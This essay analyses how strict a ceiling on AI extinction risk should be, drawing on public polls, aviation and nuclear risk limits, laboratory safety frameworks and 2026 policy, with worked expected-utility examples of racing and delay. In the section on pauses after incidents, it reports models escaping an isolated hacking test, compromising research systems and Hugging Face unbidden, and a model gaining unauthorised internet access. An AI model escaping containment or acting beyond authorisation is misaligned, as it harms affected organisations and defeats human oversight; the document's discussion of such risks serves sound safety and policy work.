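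The University of Queensland team finished its technical report on the survey in November 2025, according to UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Neither article gives the wording of the question, and "AI systems" could mean a chatbot, a self-driving car or a superintelligence. In October 2025, the polling firm Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 75% said no. The two surveys sampled different people, but many of those who want aviation-level safety were presumably not thinking about extinction.

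### Deaths per flight and deaths per year

Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as one in 30 million, and the forecasters' lowest estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2%. The second risk is 600,000 times the first, so the published gap of 4,000 must come from a different comparison, apparently of deaths per year. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day. This fits the five Dreamliner crashes a day that Noetel asks readers to imagine.

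The estimates probably come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. If extinction kills eight billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, those odds imply an average of about 590,000 expected deaths a year over 75 years. The AI experts' odds, 12% and 3%, imply about 4.2 million a year, or 28,000 times aviation's annual deaths.

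Both sides of the ratio are therefore in the same units, but aviation's 150 deaths happen in a typical year, while the 590,000 is an average of a very probable zero and a small chance of hundreds of millions or more. The ratio also depends on how much people fly. The average person takes about one flight every two years. For someone who takes 20 flights a year, the forecasters' estimate makes AI about 110 times as dangerous as flying.

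Applying the same arithmetic to the 94% result gives a ceiling on extinction risk. For AI to kill no more people on average than aviation does, the chance of extinction between now and 2100 must stay below about one in 700,000.

### What people say they would accept

No published survey seems to ask people how much risk of human extinction they would accept for a large benefit. The Queensland survey comes closest. Half of its respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, whereas under Bostrom's simplest formula the 20 years alone would justify a 33% risk of extinction. But up to half would accept the 1% risk, which is about 7,000 times the ceiling that aviation-level safety implies. Some respondents must therefore have given conflicting answers about this trade-off and about aviation-level safety, unless they had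 quite different dangers in mind for the two questions.

Respondents agreed more about waiting. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay, though many of them would die before it ended. These answers favour Delay over Launch, but they don't show that people want a strict ceiling, because 0.5% is still far above aviation's level of risk.

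Most Americans also want caution. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% chose "never". Yet 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. Respondents rated each reason separately, so the survey doesn't show how much risk of extinction they would accept for those benefits.

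Some of the support is also indiscriminate. Among respondents who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have backed both. Answers also depend on the options offered. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) describes a survey of 2,010 Australians in which 53% chose balanced rules for AI and 36% chose strict ones. When people had only two options, 69% chose strict rules.

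People who give frightening answers about AI are also not always very concerned about it. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered American voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. About 2% did both. The rest of the 27% may have used "likely" loosely, or doubted that politicians could do anything about the risk.

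The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Taken literally, a guarantee means zero risk, which no engineer can offer even for an airliner. The polls are good evidence that most people want more caution than they think they are getting, but they give little support for any particular ceiling on risk.

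### How regulators choose the number

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can decide how safe is safe enough until society has agreed which risks it will take for which benefits, and that this discussion is largely missing for AI. The question goes back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear power engineer who tried in 1969 to infer an answer from the risks people already tolerated. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. He also found that they accept more risk when the benefits are larger, which is a reason to doubt that any fixed ceiling matches what people want.

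In American aviation, the regulator sets a limit on risk that manufacturers must meet. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one plane. Regulators based the number on the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

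*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep making the plant safer until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ceiling therefore rules out only the worst cases, and the rest depend on a form of cost-benefit analysis.

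*Affirmative safety* (2024) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks of death that Americans face. Developers must also show that new designs would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were old designs, so the comparison is a little unfair to new ones. Still, nuclear regulators can at least check their calculations against an operating record.

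A risk limit copied from another industry can be far too loose for extinction. A chance of one in a billion per hour, kept up for ten years, comes to about one in 11,000. That is a strict limit for an accident that kills 300 people, but for extinction it allows 700,000 deaths on average. Some regulators demand lower probabilities for deadlier accidents. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years and one that kills 100 only once in ten million, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times less likely. Extending the guideline to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 6 × 10^22 a year.

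*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no method from other industries that fits every case. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 166 experts generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together but disagreed about how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers mostly use thresholds for what a system can do as a substitute for limits on the probability of harm.

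### Three in a million

The nearest precedent for a ceiling on extinction risk comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said he would have stopped the work if the chance of this were more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculations put the chance slightly lower and the project continued.

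Hans Bethe, who did some of the first calculations, later said that ignition was impossible and that nobody had worked out a probability for it. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Compton's figure rests on one magazine interview, and no known calculation produced it.

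Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that, above the limit, it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A ceiling on risk works this way because it stays the same however bad the alternative is. Max Tegmark and other researchers have since urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, before they build one.

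### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a laboratory did calculate that probability and got one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 why nobody should take such a result at face value. The calculation gives the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

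If the argument has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% when it is wrong, the second term is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total risk can't be lower than this, even if catastrophe is impossible when the argument is correct.

An argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model omits something, or someone miscalculates. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, thought one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The lithium reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

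Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure has the same weakness. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, so engineers multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If three hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. The DC-10 airliner's makers considered such a triple failure about that unlikely. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a United Airlines DC-10 and the fragments disabled all three systems at once, causing a crash that killed 112 people.

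Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used retractions of scientific papers to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and many flawed papers surely go unnoticed. If a failed safety argument for superintelligence would leave a 10% risk of extinction, getting the risk below one in a million requires an argument with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of being flawed, which is lower than the retraction rate alone.

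A second argument helps if it could fail only for different reasons than the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, would both be wrong one time in a million. If the risk is 10% when both are wrong, the total risk is one in ten million. But two arguments from the same laboratory are likely to share tests and assumptions. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the total risk rises to one in 100,000.

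The limit depends on a guess about how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed. If the danger was far-fetched to begin with, that risk may also be tiny, and a flaw in the argument then changes little. Superintelligence isn't a far-fetched danger to anyone who starts from an estimate of 5% or 10%. Allowing for error also doesn't justify raising every estimate. A 0.1% chance of error can multiply an estimate of one in a billion by thousands, but it barely changes an estimate of 10%.

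### One in a million in the worked choice

A risk ceiling of one in a million, close to what the Queensland respondents' aviation standard implies, rules out both Launch and Delay. It leaves only Never, no matter how valuable utopia would be. Launch's 10% risk is 100,000 times the ceiling, and the 5% risk of Delay's later launch is 50,000 times the ceiling.

Ignoring benefits in this way is partly a strength. A laboratory can't win permission for a 50% risk by promising longer lives or a richer galaxy, which prevents Pascal's mugging, where a large enough promised payoff outweighs any improbability. A court can also compare an estimate with a fixed number more easily than it can review an official's opinion about the value of utopia. Most importantly, almost no one whom a launch might kill has agreed to it, and some would gain little from its success. A regulator using cost-benefit analysis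 could still approve the launch if other people's gains exceeded their losses, whereas a ceiling limits the risk that anyone may impose on them.

A ceiling would be hard to enforce, though, because an AI laboratory would have to submit a judgement of its risk, while an aircraft manufacturer can submit test results for each part. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that AI developers already use safety engineering terms for claims that nobody can verify. A ceiling would give them a reason to argue that their risk falls below it, and the regulator would have to find the flaw in the argument.

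The more serious objection is that a ceiling on the risk of launching ignores the risk of not launching. At the assumed 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe during the wait, the cumulative risk reaches one in a million in about nine hours. If the ceiling applied to every option, it would forbid them all, including waiting.

Suppose safety work keeps halving the risk of a launch every ten years, as it does in the first decade of Delay, and the government permits a launch once the risk falls to the ceiling. The example ignores any dangers after a successful launch.

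| Ceiling on launch risk | Years of waiting | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Launch) | 0 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 5% (Delay) | 10 | 5.95% | 3.76 |
| 1% | 33 | 4.2% | 3.83 |
| 0.1% | 66 | 6.6% | 3.74 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| One in a million | 166 | 15.4% | 3.39 |

The strictest ceiling leads to the highest total risk, because people are exposed to other catastrophes for 166 years while they wait for a nearly risk-free launch. A ceiling of about 1.4% gives the best odds of survival. A government could write that figure into law and keep most of the advantages of a simple limit, but it would first have to estimate how dangerous the present is and how fast safety work progresses. If the present were ten times safer than the example assumes, or safety work ten times faster, the best ceiling would be about 0.14%.

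## The rules that laboratories and governments follow in practice

As of December 2026, no leading laboratory or government has set a maximum probability of human extinction from AI. The main companies have instead promised to add safeguards when a model gains certain dangerous abilities, and most of the new laws require them to publish such promises and report accidents. Several of the promises depend on what competitors do, because if one company stops alone, a less careful rival may launch instead.

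### Thresholds for what a model can do

A typical company safety policy lists dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. When tests suggest that a model has one of them, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before going further. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies also tend to include a promise to halt development if the safeguards can't be ready in time.

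OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. A model that reaches either threshold can still be released with sufficient safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

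A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to a risk ceiling. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an "acceptable" level. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with European and Californian rules. Staff consider the size and probability of the harm, and leave a margin for error. They have sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because they could not rule it out. The framework does not list the model's benefits among the considerations. But OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk and relies on "holistic judgment", so outsiders can't check its decision against a number. Allowing that check was one of the main advantages of a ceiling.

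The framework also uses "severe" for very different disasters, from a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage up to human extinction. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 51 people means about half a death on average, while a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million. A company might reasonably accept the first risk, so it needs a separate and much stricter standard for the second.

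At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind also decides internally. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google's governance bodies judge whether the argument is good enough, and the framework states no maximum probability of harm. Google adds that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

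### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment. In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary protections were already in place, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists.

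GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the difference between the two lists in Anthropic's policy. The first contains recommendations for the whole industry, including that developers of sufficiently capable models should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic will try to advance these recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. The second list contains what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping a set level of protection on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

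Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Time also reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports.

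People disagree about whether the company broke its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter pointed out that an early description of such policies promised to delay development "if needed" and made no exception for cases where rivals kept going. But the same description also warned that voluntary commitments might bind only responsible developers, so readers had some notice of the problem.

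The phrase "more likely" requires a comparison. If rivals already expose the world to a 15% risk, a new model that adds nothing to that risk can pass, while a ceiling of 1% would rule it out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar clause, under which the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

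### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after something had gone wrong. In the summer, its models broke out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They compromised some of the company's own research systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks.

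OpenAI also introduced a rule for future alarms, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run. This puts the burden of proof on continuing the run, as the stronger forms of the precautionary principle do. An expected-utility maximiser would probably approve, because a pause of a few hours does little harm and staff can reverse it.

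The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but too prone to unauthorised behaviour.

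By November, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these measures, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also wants safety cases for training itself, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

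So far, OpenAI has learned about danger largely from failures, as aviation did. That worked in September because the model that escaped did little damage and people could still switch it off, which may not be true of a superintelligence.

Anthropic at first argued that it did not need to pause as OpenAI had, because its guardrails prevented the behaviour that led to OpenAI's pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay.

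As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait absurdly short. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

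A short wait reduces risk more when safety work progresses faster. If the launch risk starts at 10% and safety work halves it every ten years, as in Delay, waiting 14 days lowers it by less than 0.03 percentage points and waiting six weeks lowers it by about 0.08. At the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenarios, where the risk falls by 70% a year, 14 days would lower it to about 9.5% and six weeks to 8.7%. Both calculations assume staff spend the whole wait on safety.

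Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, so six would add 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. By that standard, the delay under the proposed law might be long enough, but 12 weeks would not be.

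Amodei favours slowing down now because researchers can finally use the time to learn something. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying that period's models to understand dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. This is the option-value argument, which favours waiting only while people are learning. He does not give a probability at which Anthropic would wait longer.

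### A limit on intelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Their plan, summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), would allow the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

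Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Almost any decision rule supports that preference, because the choice is between the present world and a certain loss of control. The decision is harder when a launch would probably leave people in control but might not, and they don't say how large a chance of losing control they would accept.

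In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, since a limit that moves only when safety improves is a kind of Delay. But Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty, so the plan does not yet constrain anyone.

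Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI's ability comes from learning to predict text. Perplexity measures how well a model does this:

perplexity = e^L

where L, the loss, is the average of −log(p), and p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

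Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, and perplexity doesn't measure its effects.

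Ivanov's study of models that anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, provides some evidence of how much such a limit would miss. Among models with the same perplexity, a general capability score still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading laboratories, a system that was five years away would still arrive in under ten. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once developers put all their effort into whatever the limit left free. That uncertainty supports Kaplan's position, because companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to do so.

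### What the laws require

Of the main government measures, only the European Union's code of practice requires a developer to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Must the developer judge the risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law | Assess severe risks, set criteria for accepting them, and proceed only if the model meets the criteria | Yes, by its own criteria |
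| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not so far; standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 |

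The New York details come from the news site The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster, which calls the audit requirement the first in any state. Reuters reported the accord's deadlines on 3 December. The six companies that have agreed to them are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The European code resembles a risk ceiling, but each company sets its own. A developer that met a lenient standard would therefore comply more easily than one that narrowly missed a strict standard. Officials can still question a company's criteria, and the law behind the code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

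In 2025, New York legislators passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The heaviest duties in both states apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a condition that Lawfare describes as a way to spare small firms. New York's fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

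Disclosure can still change behaviour. California can fine a company for failing to follow its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But a company can avoid fines by promising less. An audit has the same weakness if the auditor checks only whether the company kept its promises.

The Californian law may also miss some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. As methods become more efficient, a threshold based on computing power covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem because its thresholds depend on what a model can do.

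Amodei wants stronger laws. In June he called for compulsory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company and limiting the speed of self-improvement. A government with the power to block models would need a rule for when to use it, because a requirement to publish a framework gives officials no grounds for refusing a model.

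### If a rival would launch anyway

The argument from competition is that a careful laboratory should launch first if a rival would otherwise launch at greater risk. Suppose the careful laboratory could launch superintelligence now at a 10% extinction risk, and a rival will launch at 15% if it holds back. If we value survival at 4 on average and extinction at 0, the careful laboratory's launch has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the rival's has 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. Launching first therefore seems better for humanity. A 1% ceiling on extinction risk would stop the careful laboratory from launching, and the rival would then launch at 15% risk.

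This works only if the first launch makes the second harmless, for instance by helping people defend themselves. If both laboratories launched and the risks were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, and the expected utility would fall to 3.06, which is worse than if the rival launched alone. With these numbers, the careful laboratory should launch only if it has at least a 63% chance of neutralising the rival's system. A company that cites competition should therefore explain to the public how its own launch would stop anyone else's.

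Another problem arises when every laboratory reasons this way. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each month of safety work lowers the risk of a launch by one percentage point. Each laboratory trusts its own methods more and thinks the other's launch would be five percentage points riskier than its own on the same date.

1. Laboratory A plans to launch when it puts its own risk at 10%.
2. Laboratory B thinks A's launch would carry a 15% risk. It decides to launch four months earlier, at what it considers a 14% risk.
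3. A thinks B's new plan carries a 19% risk, so it moves its own launch four months ahead of B's, at 18%.
4. B puts that at 23% and moves ahead again, at 22%.

At each step, the company that moves believes it has made the world one point safer. After three moves, the risk of the planned launch, as estimated by the company carrying it out, has risen from 10% to 22%, and the launch's expected utility has fallen from 3.6 to 3.12. The sequence ends only when a system first becomes available. It happens in this example even though neither company is greedy or indifferent to extinction, because each is slightly too confident in itself, as most organisations are.

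Trust between the laboratories could prevent this. If both wait ten years, everyone gets 3.76, the value of Delay. A laboratory that launches first gets 3.6, and one that waits while its rival launches gets 3.4. A laboratory should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to wait too. But if the profit from winning the race is worth more than about 0.16 to a laboratory, on a scale where the whole present world is worth 1, it will want to launch even when it is certain that its rival would wait.

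This is a good reason for companies to let outsiders see what they are doing. Amodei thinks evaluators with employee-level access are the key to checking any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has committed to them without waiting for other companies. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. Both companies want governments to help. A law that applied to every domestic company would also remove the main objection to a ceiling, which is that a company that obeys it makes room for a less careful domestic rival. Foreign rivals would remain, which is why the proposed ban on superintelligence takes the form of a treaty.

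### The baseline and the decision rule

The table compares launching first at a 10% risk with three things that might happen otherwise. Each column applies a rule from the earlier cases: ordinary expected utility, a low ceiling on the value of utopia, or one of two degrees of Buchak's risk aversion.

| What happens | Utopia worth 10 | Utopia worth 1.2 | Utopia worth 10, r(p) = p² | Utopia worth 10, r(p) = p³ |
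|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch first at 10% | 3.6 | 0.96 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Rival launches at 15% | 3.4 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| Everyone waits, as in Delay | 3.76 | 1.003 | 1.77 | 1.11 |
| Nobody ever launches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decision rules all favour launching first if a rival would otherwise launch, and waiting if everyone else would wait too. They disagree only when the alternative is that nobody ever launches. Outside that case, a bold person and a very cautious one will give a laboratory the same advice if they agree on what its rivals would do, while two equally cautious people can give opposite advice if they disagree about that.

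This gives a lot of influence to whoever describes the alternative, usually the laboratory that wants to launch. It can make almost any risk look acceptable by assuming a worse rival. For example, launching at a 45% risk looks better than letting someone else launch at 50%. The laboratory's own behaviour also affects what its rivals do, so it can't treat their plans as fixed. If it announces that it will never stop alone, its rivals have less reason to expect restraint and more reason to hurry.

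Unlike the other rules, a ceiling on risk does not consider what would happen if the company held back. Companies would find a ceiling harder to manipulate, but a company that obeyed it might stand aside while a rival did something worse. Whether manipulation or standing aside is the greater danger depends on how often companies are right that a rival would do worse, and they have not published the evidence outsiders need to judge that.

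### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on who builds the technology and how, rather than being fixed, and that a careful company at the front can lower it for everyone. He calls this a "race to the top". Other developers copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete for the same staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

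He also weighs the benefits openly, particularly in medicine, and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. For these reasons he considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". But he concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

In the worked example, safety work lowers the launch risk by about 7% a year, so launching a year sooner adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to a 10% risk and avoids 0.1 points of danger from waiting. To offset the difference, Anthropic's influence would have to lower the industry's risk by about 0.6 points for every year by which it brings superintelligence closer. The recruitment story is decent evidence that competitors copy popular practices, but it isn't evidence that extinction has become any less likely.

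The Center for AI Safety organised a statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral promises to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the Center counted more than 1,000 within a week.

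A company can warn of a race and still believe that joining is the least bad option, so the charge of inconsistency alone does not refute Amodei. The complaint about February is more serious. Other laboratories are more likely to wait if they can rely on Anthropic to wait, and a promise that lapses when competitors move quickly is least reliable when those laboratories most need it. The six-week delay, which Amodei disclosed after the statement appeared, shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone. He described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a delay of years would need an agreement or a law.

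Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what probability of disaster would convince him of this, though his own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome has not been high enough to do so.
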